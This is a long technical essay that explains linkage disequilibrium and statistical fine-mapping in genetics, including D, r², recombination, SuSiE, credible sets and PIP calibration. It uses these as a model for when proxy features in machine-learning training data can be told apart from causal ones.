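# Linkage disequilibrium as a model of proxy features in machine learning, and when a proxy can be separated from the cause

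## What linkage disequilibrium is, and how it maps onto training data

Linkage disequilibrium (LD) is the non-random co-occurrence of genetic variants at two places in the genome within a population. If people who carry one variant also tend to carry another, the two are in LD, and each predicts the other. Geneticists rely on LD to search for the causes of disease, but it also makes those causes harder to identify. A harmless variant can predict a disease only because people usually inherit it together with the variant that causes the disease. A study that finds the harmless variant shows roughly where the cause is in the genome, but doesn't identify it.

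Machine learning has a similar problem. A system that learns from examples picks up whatever predicts the right answer, including properties that merely occur alongside the one that matters. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe a standard example in which most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on them can learn to sort the animals by background. A *causal feature* is a property of the input that determines the correct label (or the reward or human preference, in systems that learn from those). A *proxy feature* predicts the label in the training data only because it occurs with a causal feature. In the photographs, the animal's shape is a causal feature and the grass is a proxy.

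Geneticists have studied their version of the problem for about a century and have exact mathematics for it. If the two problems match, a machine-learning engineer can use the same mathematics to work out when a proxy can be separated from the cause and what data that requires.

### Variants, haplotypes and recombination

DNA is a long sequence of four letters, and people carry it in pairs of chromosomes, one of each pair from each parent. At most positions everyone has the same letter. Where people differ, the alternatives are called *alleles*. The most common difference is a single changed letter, called a single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP). Most SNPs have little effect on the body (Bush and Moore, 2012, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*). A *causal variant* is a difference that itself changes a trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes. A *marker* is a variant that predicts the trait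 only because it is correlated with a causal variant.

The string of alleles along a single chromosome is a *haplotype*. When the body makes an egg or a sperm cell, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange segments in a process called *recombination*, so a child receives a patchwork of its grandparents' chromosomes. There are often only one or two exchanges per chromosome in a generation, so alleles that are close together are nearly always inherited together.

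Real genomes contain far fewer haplotypes than their SNPs would allow. Pirinen (2023), in *Linkage disequilibrium (LD) and fine-mapping*, takes nine SNPs from a stretch of 2,500 letters on chromosome 1. In a sample of southern Han Chinese, five of the nine vary, which would allow 32 haplotypes, but only four occur. In a Kenyan sample, all nine vary, which would allow 512, but only eight occur. In a Finnish sample, two of the SNPs match perfectly. Whoever has a T at one has a T at the other, so any study of Finns like these would return identical results for both.

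This redundancy made large genetic studies affordable. Bush and Moore report that 500,000 to one million well-chosen markers capture more than 80% of the common SNPs in populations of European descent, because each marker is a proxy for nearby SNPs.

### D, D′ and r²

Call the allele of interest at one position A and the allele at another position B. P(A) is the share of chromosomes in the population that carry A, and P(AB) is the share that carry both. If the two were independent, P(AB) would equal P(A)P(B). The coefficient of linkage disequilibrium is the departure from that:

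D = P(AB) − P(A)P(B)

Suppose allele A is on half of all chromosomes and allele B is also on half. If the two were independent, 25% of chromosomes would carry both. If 45% actually carry both, D = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Another 45% then carry neither, 5% carry only A and 5% carry only B.

The size of D depends on how common the alleles are, which makes it awkward to compare across pairs. Geneticists use two rescaled versions. D′ divides D by the largest value it could take given the allele frequencies. For positive D that maximum is the smaller of P(A)(1 − P(B)) and (1 − P(A))P(B), here 0.25, so D′ = 0.8. The other is the squared correlation:

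r² = D² / [P(A)(1 − P(A)) P(B)(1 − P(B))]

which in the example is 0.04 / 0.0625 = 0.64. It runs from 0, for independent variants, to 1, for variants that are interchangeable in the data.

D′ and r² can differ widely. Suppose allele A is on 5% of chromosomes, allele B is on half of them, and every chromosome with A also has B. Then D is 0.025, the maximum possible at these frequencies, so D′ = 1. But r² is only about 0.05, because most chromosomes with B lack A. For r² to be near 1, the two alleles must be about equally common.

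The same arithmetic applies to any two yes-or-no features of a training set, with examples in place of chromosomes. If every cow in a photo collection stands on grass but many photos of grass contain no cow, D′ is 1 and r² may be low. The photos of grass without cows are *distinguishing examples*, meaning training examples in which the causal feature and the proxy point to different answers. There are none when r² is 1. In the first calculation above, they make up one example in ten.

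### Where LD comes from

Every new mutation appears on a single chromosome, so it starts in LD with the other alleles on that chromosome. Over the generations, recombination shortens the segment of the original chromosome that is inherited with the mutation.

Chance also creates LD. A finite population is a random sample of the previous generation's chromosomes, so some haplotypes become common by luck, a process called genetic drift. *Exact Distribution of Linkage Disequilibrium in the Presence of Mutation* (Qu, Kachman and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual approximation for the balance between drift and recombination without new mutation. The expected r² settles near 1/(1 + 4Nc), where N is the effective number of breeding individuals and c is the probability that recombination separates the two positions in one generation. For Holstein cattle, N is about 50. Neighbouring markers on a dense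 panel have a c of roughly 0.00006, so their expected r² is almost 1. At c = 0.1, it is about 0.05.

Selection can raise or lower LD. One way it raises LD is hitchhiking, in which a favoured allele spreads and its neighbours spread with it. The same effect occurs in genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of bits by selection and recombination. In the early 1990s Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, analysed a test problem in which a 64-bit string scored only for completed blocks of eight ones. Once a string completed a block, its copies took over the population and carried along any useless zeros in their other positions. At least partly for that reason, the algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to solve the problem, while a method that flips one random bit at a time needed 6,179. Hitchhiking fell when the researchers put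 24 irrelevant positions between blocks, enlarged the population and slowed selection.

Admixture, the merging of populations, can also create LD. For example, two populations might each have no LD, with A and B both at a frequency of 0.9 in one population and 0.1 in the other. Pooling them in equal numbers gives P(A) = P(B) = 0.5, but P(AB) = (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so D = 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which is a strong association between the alleles.

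Admixture shows why LD differs from physical *linkage*. Two positions are linked if they lie close enough on one chromosome to pass together from parent to child, whereas LD is a property of a population. Alleles on different chromosomes can be in LD just after two populations merge, and tightly linked alleles can be in equilibrium after enough generations.

LD near a causal variant is also distinct from confounding by population structure. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (Li, Sesia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an allele that is more common in a group of shared ancestry that also happens to eat a less healthy diet. The allele will then be associated with diabetes in the pooled data. *Implicit Causal Models for Genome-wide Association Studies* (2017) treats relatedness among the people sampled as a second source of confounding.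 A marker in LD with a nearby causal variant helps geneticists locate that variant, but searching near an allele that is associated with diabetes only through diet will find no causal variant.

Machine learning has this second problem too. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study of a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position varied slightly between hospitals, so it carried information about the hospital and therefore about how common pneumonia was among its patients. The hospitals correspond to ancestral groups, and the token's position corresponds to the allele that tracks diet.

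### How recombination breaks LD, and how new data do the same

Assume a large population that mates at random, with no selection. Take any chromosome in the next generation and look at the two positions. With probability 1 − c no recombination has come between them, and the chromosome carries AB with the old probability P(AB). With probability c the two positions come from different parental chromosomes, whose alleles are independent, and the chance of AB is P(A)P(B). So

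P(AB) in the next generation = (1 − c) P(AB) + c P(A)P(B)

Recombination reshuffles alleles without changing how common they are, so P(A)P(B) stays fixed. Subtract it from both sides and what remains is D(t + 1) = (1 − c) D(t), or over t generations:

D(t) = D(0)(1 − c)^t

For positions on different chromosomes, c is 0.5 and D halves every generation, so the D of 0.20 in the worked example would drop to about 0.0002 in ten generations. Halving takes 69 generations at c = 0.01 and about 6,900 at c = 0.0001, which is why positions close together on a chromosome stay correlated for so long.

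Now let A stand for the presence of a causal feature in a training example and B for the presence of a proxy. Remove a random fraction f of the dataset and put in the same number of new examples, in which someone has paired the two features at random while keeping each as common as before. The share of examples with both features becomes

(1 − f) P(AB) + f P(A)P(B)

This is the recombination equation with f in place of c. Subtracting P(A)P(B) gives a new D of (1 − f)D. One round of replacement has the same effect on a dataset as one generation of recombination at rate c = f has on a population, and t rounds multiply D by (1 − f)^t.

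Replacing 10% of the data lowers D from 0.20 to 0.18. Because r² is proportional to D², it falls from 0.64 to about 0.52. The share of distinguishing examples rises from 10% to 14%.

The identity holds if the new examples keep the old frequencies. Recombination does this automatically, but a data engineer may not. If both features are rarer or both are more common in the new batch, the pool gains an extra term, f(1 − f) times the product of the two differences in frequency, which is the admixture effect described above. A careless batch of "balanced" data can therefore put back some of the correlation it was supposed to remove. The new examples must also be labelled correctly. A causal variant on a recombinant chromosome raises the risk of disease whatever lies beside it, but a photograph of a cow on sand helps only if somebody labels it "cow".

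An engineer can also add only examples that have one feature without the other, which recombination cannot do. If each feature appears in 50% of the dataset and the new examples are split evenly between A alone and B alone, replacing 44% of the dataset reduces D from 0.20 to zero. If the new examples pair the features at random, D reaches zero only when the whole dataset is replaced.

More data from the same distribution does not change D, because the three probabilities stay the same. A larger sample measures D more precisely and adds distinguishing examples at the same rate as before, which may help a lot or not at all. For ordinary regression, Pirinen shows that estimating the separate effects of two correlated variants inflates the standard error by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At r² = 0.64, a study needs about 2.8 times the data to recover the lost precision, and at 0.99 it needs 100 times.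 At r² = 1, the effects cannot be separated statistically at any sample size. This result applies when a statistician fits both variants together to estimate the effect of each. Whether a neural network makes similarly good use of a few distinguishing examples is an empirical question.

### Indirect association

A genome-wide association study measures many markers in many people and tests them one at a time for correlation with a trait. If the causal variant is measured and correlates with the trait, Bush and Moore call the association direct. If the study measures only a marker correlated with the causal variant, they call the association indirect. The study alone cannot establish whether an association is direct or indirect.

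The strength of an indirect association depends on r. If the causal variant and the marker are each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the trait equals λ times the causal variant plus independent noise, then the covariance of the marker with the trait is rλ. A regression on the marker alone therefore gives an effect r times the true one. For the small effects typical of common variants, the standard error is nearly the same whether the regression uses the marker or the causal variant, so the marker's expected test statistic is about r times the causal variant's. Test statistics grow with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the effect through the marker takes about 1/r² times as many people as detecting it through the causal variant. With r² = 0.64, that is about 1.56 times as many.

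Pirinen simulated this 1,000 times with 1,000 people each. One variant had a true effect of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.2. The other had no effect, a frequency of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.6 with the first. The estimates for the variant with no effect centred on about 0.1 rather than zero, and in a few runs its p-value was lower than the causal variant's.

Causes are harder to tell from proxies when there are several of them. In a second simulation, Pirinen used 74 real variants around the gene *APOE* and gave three of them an effect of 0.3. Some variants with no effect of their own were in LD with more than one of the three, so their apparent effects were weighted sums of the causal effects and looked stronger than those of some real causes. Similarly, a proxy feature that is correlated with two or three causal features can be a better single predictor than any of them, and a learner that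 favors strong single predictors is likely to use it.

Fine-mapping is a set of methods for finding the causal variant among its neighbours. It gives each variant a probability of being causal (its posterior inclusion probability, or PIP) instead of ranking variants by strength of association, and it identifies a *credible set* of variants likely to contain a cause. Prediction can often be done without fine-mapping. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) notes that a marker in LD with the causal variant can predict as well as the variant itself, though perhaps not in another population.

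### The correspondence

| Genetics | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Variant | Feature of the input |
| Causal variant | Causal feature |
| Marker | Proxy feature |
| Trait | Label, reward or preference |
| Haplotype | Combination of features in one example |
| Population | Environment: a source of data with its own pattern of correlations |
| Recombination | Arrival of distinguishing examples |

The last row is the loosest match. Recombination happens on its own every generation, at a rate that depends on where the two positions lie, while the correlations in a dataset don't change until somebody changes the data. The genome's numbered positions also give geneticists a complete list of candidates in a region. Images and paragraphs have no such list, so their features are whichever ones a researcher thought to name.

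No published work appears to make this comparison in full, although several make parts of it. Li and colleagues treat human populations of different ancestry as environments and look for associations that persist in all of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) includes medical genomics among its examples of pipelines whose data don't determine a single predictor. The most extensive recent borrowing from population genetics, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), presents a dictionary that applies the field's terms to populations of AI models that learn from one another's output. The dictionary defines recombination as merging two trained models and has no entry for LD or proxy features.

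### Two causal questions

The causal question for a geneticist studying a disease is which variant changes the risk. In machine learning there are two causal questions: which feature determines the correct label in the world, and which feature drives the model's output.

Both are questions about interventions, which change one variable on purpose while holding the others fixed. The first is whether changing the feature changes the correct label, and the second is whether it changes the prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) build their analysis on this distinction in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In one of their examples, a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, though the developer may think that sentiment should not matter. They call a predictor counterfactually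 invariant to a property if changing that property never changes its output.

We can't answer either question by measuring LD in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a pattern in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that pattern. When r² is high, a model can use the proxy, but we have to test the model to find out whether it does.

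D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. In their experiments, models that differed only in their random seed scored alike on such data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned. Genetics would lead us to expect about the same when r² is near 1, because the data then barely distinguish the causal feature from the proxy, and something else has to determine which one the model uses.

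They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the proxy improves prediction on the training distribution. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so the ink carries information that the rest of the image lacks. Similarly, a genetic marker can carry information about a nearby causal variant that nobody measured. Distinguishing examples can show which of two visible features to use, but they can't reveal an unmeasured cause, and a model that learns to ignore the ink will do worse on pictures from the same clinic.

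The direction of causation is also clearer in genetics. Genotypes come before traits, as Li and colleagues point out, so a trait cannot have caused the variant. In machine learning, labels often cause features. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting a film review's star rating from its text, where the reviewer's opinion produces the words and the model infers the opinion from them. A feature can then "determine" the correct label only in the sense of revealing it. In the film case, an invariant model's predictions should be independent of the irrelevant property among reviews with the same rating. In the shoe case, if a common cause links sentiment to votes and the sample is otherwise unselected, the predictions should be independent of sentiment overall. These two requirements generally conflict, so a developer who has the causal structure wrong may train the model to meet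 the wrong one.

Machine learning researchers usually call a proxy "spurious", but the word has too many meanings to use safely. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found researchers calling a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed to generalise, because a human would not use it, or because it was harmful. In statistics the word means non-causal. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from the statistical sense in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, but they explain the name by the tendency of such correlations to change when the data shift, which is a different property. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but, as Bell and Wang observe, a model that predicted the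 tides from moonlight might still do fairly well. A marker in LD is also non-causal, yet within its own population it is as good a predictor as its r² allows.

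## Statistical fine-mapping: finding the cause among correlated variants

Fine-mapping starts from the list of regions that a genome-wide association study produces. The candidates in a region can be very hard to tell apart. In *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022) used 200 regions of about 1,000 SNPs each from the UK Biobank, a large British collection of genetic and health data. On average, 30 SNPs in a region had a correlation above 0.9 with at least one other SNP, and 14 had one above 0.99.

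### A region with five variants

*Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* (Li and Zhou, 2025) illustrates the problem with a region of five variants. Variants 3 and 5 are causal. The other three have no effect, but variant 4 is in LD with both causes and has the strongest association.

For example, suppose variant 4 has a correlation of 0.9 with variant 3 and 0.4 with variant 5, while 3 and 5 are uncorrelated. The usual measure of an association's strength is its z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If variants 3 and 5 each have an expected z-score of 10, then variant 4's is 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 13.

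The simplest method is to pick the variant with the strongest association. Here that is variant 4, a marker, so the method misses both causes. A larger study doesn't help, because all the z-scores grow by the same factor. With four times as many people, they would be 20, 20 and 26.

Stepwise conditional analysis, a more careful method, puts the top variant into a regression and retests the others with it in the model. Each remaining variant's expected z-score becomes its old one minus r × 13, divided by √(1 − r²), where r is its correlation with variant 4. For variant 5 this gives (10 − 5.2)/0.92, or about 5.2. For variant 3 it gives (10 − 11.7)/0.44, or about −3.9. The sign flips because variant 4's z-score of 13 includes part of variant 5's effect, which makes r × 13 larger than variant 3's original z-score. The procedure therefore adds variant 5. With variants 4 and 5 both in the model,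 variant 3's z-score is 1.9, below the conventional cut-off of 1.96, so the procedure stops.

The procedure selects variants 4 and 5, as in Li and Zhou's illustration. Variant 5 is a cause, but variant 4 is only a marker, and variant 3 is left out. A sample four times as large would add variant 3 but not remove variant 4, because the procedure never drops a variant once it has selected it. The output also doesn't show that another pair might explain the data better. If two variants are in perfect LD and one is causal, the order of testing decides which one is selected, so the procedure misses the cause half the time.

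A joint analysis compares combinations of variants. With these numbers, the likelihood for variants 3 and 5 together is about 6 times that for 4 and 5, and more than 2,000 times that for 3 and 4. Variant 5 is therefore almost certainly causal, variant 3 probably is, and variant 4 remains possible.

Random error in a real sample can affect whether variant 3 or variant 4 ranks higher. In Li and Zhou's illustration of the output, variant 5 has a PIP of 0.9, variant 4 has 0.5 and variant 3 has 0.4. Variants 3 and 4 form one credible set, and variant 5 forms another by itself. The marker, variant 4, still ranks slightly above the cause, variant 3, but their credible set includes the cause, and the two sets show that the region has two separate signals.

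### The regression and its prior

Almost all fine-mapping methods start from the same equation:

y = Xβ + ε

Here y holds the trait values of n people. X is a table with a row for each person and a column for each of p variants, and each entry is usually the number of copies of an allele that the person has (0, 1 or 2). The vector β holds the effect of each variant, and ε is everything else that influences the trait, treated as independent normal noise. Because the equation includes all the variants, each coefficient measures what a variant adds beyond the others, and the calculation accounts for the LD between them.

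Ordinary regression gives very imprecise estimates when thousands of columns are nearly identical. Bayesian variable selection adds the assumption that most effects are exactly zero. The most common version, the spike-and-slab prior, gives each variant a small probability π of being causal. If the variant is causal, its effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero; otherwise its effect is zero. Some programs set π to 1/p, where p is the number of variants in the region, which means expecting one cause per region. The prior treats variants as independent, so LD with a causal variant doesn't by itself raise a variant's prior probability of being causal.

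Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for every combination of causal variants, and a variant's PIP is the total probability of the combinations that include it. Five variants have only 32 combinations, but a thousand have about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to check. Two early programs, CAVIAR and PAINTOR, allowed at most two causal variants by default, which reduces the number for a thousand variants to about 500,000. Later programs search only the more promising combinations.

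### One cause

The calculation is much easier if the region has exactly one causal variant. There are then only p possibilities, one for each variant. The Bayes factor BF(j) is the probability of the data if variant j is the only cause, divided by their probability if the region has no cause. If all the variants are equally likely beforehand, then

PIP(j) = BF(j) / ΣBF(k)

where the sum runs over all the variants in the region. A geneticist who has reason to favour some variants, perhaps because they alter a protein, can multiply each Bayes factor by a prior weight.

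Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model*, give a standard approximation to the Bayes factor that needs only the results for that one variant:

BF ≈ √[s²/(σ² + s²)] × exp[(z²/2) × σ²/(σ² + s²)]

where z is the variant's z-score, s is the standard error of its estimated effect and σ² is the prior variance of a causal effect. To build a 95% credible set, rank the variants by PIP and add them from the top until the total reaches 0.95.

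Morris (2014), in *Fine Mapping of Type 2 Diabetes Susceptibility Loci*, writes that using such a set means assuming that the region has only one causal variant and that the study has tested it.

### How well the data can separate two variants

Take two equally common variants, exactly one of which is causal. If the prior on effect size is broad, σ² is much larger than s². The fraction in the exponent is then close to 1, and the square-root factor is the same for both variants and cancels. The odds in favour of the first variant are

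exp[(z₁² − z₂²)/2]

For z-scores of 7 and 6, this gives odds of 665 to 1, or a PIP of 0.9985 for the stronger variant. Zou and colleagues ran the same example through their software with a prior that was not perfectly flat and got 0.9983.

This formula doesn't include the correlation between the variants, but LD still matters because it keeps their z-scores close together. At r² = 0.99 the two typically differ by only about 0.1, so z-scores of 7 and 6 would suggest an error in the data.

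Let λ be the causal variant's expected z-score. The marker's expected z-score is then rλ. Each observed z-score has a variance of 1, so z₁² averages λ² + 1 and z₂² averages r²λ² + 1. Half the difference is the average logarithm of the odds, so the typical odds in favour of the cause are

exp[λ²(1 − r²)/2]

A z-score of about 5.5 meets the usual standard for genome-wide significance, so λ = 6 represents a solid but ordinary discovery. The table gives the typical odds at λ = 6, the chance that the marker shows a stronger association than the causal variant, and the sample size needed to bring the typical odds to 20 to 1.

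| r² | Typical odds for the cause at λ = 6 | Corresponding PIP | Chance the marker has the higher PIP | Sample needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37 to 1 | 0.97 | 8% | already enough |
| 0.9 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | 17% | 1.7 times |
| 0.99 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.54 | 38% | 17 times |
| 0.999 | 1.02 to 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 166 times |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | always tied | no sample suffices |

The last column follows because λ² grows in proportion to the number of people. For odds of 20 to 1, the exponent must be ln 20, or about 3, so λ² must be about 6/(1 − r²). At r² = 0.99 that is 600, compared with 36 in the original study, and at r² = 1 the exponent is zero whatever λ is. Even at typical odds of 20 to 1, the marker still comes out ahead in about 11% of studies.

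An association can therefore be beyond doubt while the two variants remain almost equally likely to be its cause. This is usual in a region of strong LD. Lowering r² from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the exponent as much as a tenfold increase in sample size would. Geneticists can sometimes achieve this by studying people of another ancestry, among whom the same two variants are less correlated.

The calculation also applies to any two yes-or-no features if a linear model describes the outcome reasonably well. If each feature is present in half the examples, r² = 0.99 means that the two differ in about one example in 400. Only those examples help distinguish the features, so an engineer who can collect more of them specifically doesn't need a dataset 17 times as large.

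### Several causes: the sum of single effects

*A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) starts with an example in which variables 1 and 4 are the causes. Variables 1 and 2 are identical, as are variables 3 and 4, and the two pairs are unrelated. Enough data can establish that 1 or 2 matters and that 3 or 4 matters, but no method can tell which variable in each pair is the cause, however much data there is.

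Most methods don't report this. The lasso, a common form of penalised regression, looks for one best combination of variables, and the related elastic net selects all four. Selective inference, which attaches p-values to variables an algorithm has already chosen, sometimes gives a wrong variable a highly significant p-value, because the data determine its coefficient precisely within the wrong model. Methods that limit the rate of false discoveries among single variables select none, because no single variable is certain.

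Even PIPs lose part of the answer. All four variables have a PIP of about 0.5, and those numbers alone don't show which variables are alternatives to each other. Wang and colleagues' solution is the "sum of single effects" model, or SuSiE, which writes the vector of effects as a sum:

β = β₁ + β₂ + … + β_L

Each vector in the sum has exactly one non-zero entry. Finding that entry is a one-cause problem if the other vectors are known, so the simple formula for PIPs applies. The algorithm, called iterative Bayesian stepwise selection, works as follows:

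1. Set all L effects to zero.
2. Take one effect and subtract the current estimates of all the others from the trait.
3. Fit the one-cause model to what remains. This gives each variant a probability of being the source of this effect, and an estimated size if it is.
4. Multiply the probabilities by the sizes to get the new estimate of the effect.
5. Do the same for each of the other effects, and repeat the whole cycle until the results stop changing.

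In the four-variable example, the first effect has a probability of about 0.5 of coming from variable 1 and about 0.5 of coming from variable 2. The second effect is split the same way between variables 3 and 4. Ordinary stepwise selection would pick one variable from each pair arbitrarily. A variant's overall PIP is the probability that it is the source of at least one of the L effects.

The algorithm revisits its early choices, but it can still get stuck. With the invented numbers for the five-variant region, it picks variants 4 and 5, the same wrong answer as stepwise analysis. Once the model attributes part of the signal to variant 5, variant 4 still has a higher z-score than variant 3 (10.7 versus 10). Each choice is the best available given the other, although variants 3 and 5 together fit better.

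Zou and colleagues found a similar case in their simulations. Two causal variants had opposite effects that partly cancelled, and SuSiE returned three credible sets, two of which contained no causal variant. Their remedy is to delete the variants in a credible set and refit the model, then restore the variants and refit from the new solution, keeping the result if it is better than the original. In the five-variant region, deleting variant 4 makes the algorithm select 3 and 5, and it still selects them after 4 is restored. Checking every combination of variants would avoid the problem but takes far longer. CAVIAR averaged about 25 minutes per region, even when given the true number of causal variants, while SuSiE with this refinement took about five seconds.

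Each of the L effects has its own credible set, which has a 95% probability of containing at least one causal variant. Some earlier methods instead defined a credible set as one that contains all the causal variants. Wang and colleagues consider that unattainable without strong assumptions, because finite data can't rule out a tiny effect at any variant. For the same reason, a variant outside every credible set may still be causal.

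The user has to choose L without knowing the number of causes. A common choice is 10. If there are fewer causes than that, the surplus effects have no cause to fit, and their probability spreads thinly over much of the region, which makes their credible sets too large to be useful. SuSiE removes these sets with a filter on purity, the smallest absolute correlation between any two members of a set. It discards sets with a purity below 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the exact threshold rarely matters. But purity measures only how similar the members are to one another, so a set of near-identical markers passes the filter whether or not it includes a cause.

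### When the probabilities are wrong

A PIP is reliable only if the model behind it is roughly right. A method is *calibrated* if, at every level, the PIP matches the fraction of variants that are causal, so that nine in ten variants with a PIP of 0.9 are causal. Calibration is hard to check on real data because nobody has a list of the true causal variants.

Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, checked instead whether results hold up in a larger sample. They fine-mapped ten traits, including height and cholesterol, in about 366,000 people from the UK Biobank and in a subset of 100,000 of them. Their *replication failure rate* is the share of variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the smaller sample whose PIP fell below 0.1 in the larger one. It was 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP, another widely used program. If the PIPs were accurate,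 only about 2% of those variants would be non-causal.

Across the two programs, 116 variants failed in this way and 703 kept a PIP above 0.9. Compared with the 703, the 116 were less often in parts of the genome with a known or likely function, so many were probably false discoveries. But they were still in such parts more often than variants in general, which suggests that some were real causes that the larger analysis wrongly dropped.

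Cui and colleagues found in simulations that PIPs were too high mainly because of the assumption that nearly all variants have no effect. When many small effects accounted for 75% of the trait's heritability, only about 80% of the variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, even counting those with small effects, compared with an expected 97%.

A worked example from the Stephens Lab, the University of Chicago group behind SuSiE, shows how this happens. The simulated data have 1,000 people and 5,000 variants, 23 of them causal, mostly with small effects. One variant with no effect has a z-score of 3.89, because it is weakly correlated with several causes and strongly with another, and most of their contributions have the same sign. The variant with the largest true effect has a z-score of only −0.41, because its neighbours' effects mask it. SuSiE returns five credible sets, and four contain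 no cause. Raising the purity threshold to 0.8 leaves three sets, two of which still contain no cause.

Cui and colleagues' solution, SuSiE-inf, changes the equation to y = X(β + α) + ε, where α gives every variant a small effect and β holds the few large ones. On the Stephens Lab's data, it returns a single credible set, which contains the hidden variant with the largest effect, but it misses the one true signal that SuSiE found. *SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version, SuSiE-ash, which returns three correct sets on the same data but misses the largest effect. These results come from one simulated dataset, so they show which errors can happen more than how often they happen.

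In the UK Biobank, SuSiE-inf lowered the replication failure rate substantially, but the rate remained higher than in simulations where the model was correct. SuSiE-inf also changes the meaning of "causal", because if every variant may have some effect, fine-mapping becomes a search for the variants with large effects.

**A missing cause.** In the one-cause formula, the PIPs add up to 1 whichever variants are on the list, so if the causal variant is absent, its probability goes to variants correlated with it. Suppose the list contains only two markers, which have an r² of 0.9 and 0.7 with an absent cause whose λ is 6. By the same reasoning as before, the typical odds between them are exp[36 × (0.9 − 0.7)/2], or about 37 to 1. The first marker gets a PIP of 0.97, although it has no effect.

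How much this matters depends on why the data are missing. Li and Zhou warn that PIPs lose their meaning when quality checks have removed the cause, but in Cui and colleagues' simulations of a single large cohort, removing variants this way did not harm calibration. Combining studies is riskier. *FINEMAP-miss* (2025) reports that FINEMAP is "severely miscalibrated" when some of the combined studies lack data on some variants. If only half the studies measured the cause, its z-score is lower than it would be with complete data, and a marker that all of them measured can have a higher one.

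Images and paragraphs have no complete list of features, so a high posterior inclusion probability for one feature would mean only that it is the best candidate among those the researcher listed.

Privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing individual genomes, so many fine-mapping studies use published z-scores and take the correlations between variants from a separate reference group. Errors in the reference data can then produce false results. Zou and colleagues simulated a region of 1,002 SNPs and swapped the allele labels of one non-causal SNP in the reference group. SuSiE gave that SNP a PIP of 1.00. They easily detected the error by comparing each SNP's z-score with the value expected from neighbouring SNPs.

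Smaller mismatches also reduce accuracy. When Zou and colleagues computed the correlations from the study sample itself, about 95% of the 95% credible sets contained a cause. When they used a separate reference group of 500 or 1,000 people from the same population, the share fell below 95%, and it fell further with the smaller group. The choice of LD table affected accuracy more than the choice among the best programs. The problem is harder for studies that pool many cohorts, because no single table fits all of them. In a Harvard doctoral thesis, Kanai developed a check for such pooled studies, found suspicious patterns in many published regions, and urged "extreme caution" in interpreting their results.

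Credible sets can also be larger than necessary. In *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020) simulated regions with one cause and found that the sets usually contained it more often than claimed. This happens because researchers fine-map only regions with strong associations, where effects tend to be larger than the prior assumes. In one example, a 90% credible set of eight variants had about a 97% chance of containing the cause, and four variants were enough for 90%. In weak studies, the sets could instead contain the cause less often than claimed. When they corrected for these errors in type 1 diabetes data, the 95% credible sets shrank in 27 of 39 regions.

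These sets rely on the one-cause assumption, and the simulations included neither a background of small effects nor a missing cause, so the results don't contradict those of Cui and colleagues. The studies suggest that PIPs are a good guide when the list of variants is complete, the LD table is accurate and the causes are few, but that PIPs above 0.9 in real data tend to overstate the probability that a variant is causal.

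### Statistical and biological causes

Even a perfectly calibrated PIP measures causality only in a statistical sense. Li and Zhou call a variant statistically causal if it is likely to explain the observed associations, given the data and the model's assumptions. A biologically causal variant has a direct role in the mechanism that produces the trait, which only experiments can confirm. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain why a variant is statistically but not biologically causal, but confounding might if the analysis has not fully removed the effects of ancestry. When Cui and colleagues simulated studies with no correction for ancestry, confounding made the PIPs too high.

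One common experiment is the massively parallel reporter assay. Researchers make thousands of short pieces of DNA, in pairs that differ only at one variant, and attach each piece to a gene whose activity they can measure. They put the pieces into cells and compare the gene's activity within each pair. This is an intervention on a single variant, so LD with other variants cannot explain a difference in activity.

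The results only partly agree with fine-mapping. Li and Zhou describe a study of psychiatric disorders that found 683 active variants in human neural progenitor cells, which can develop into neurons. Of these, 438 were in no credible set from FINEMAP, SuSiE or CAVIAR. Another 198 were in credible sets from all three methods, and 47 were in credible sets from one or two.

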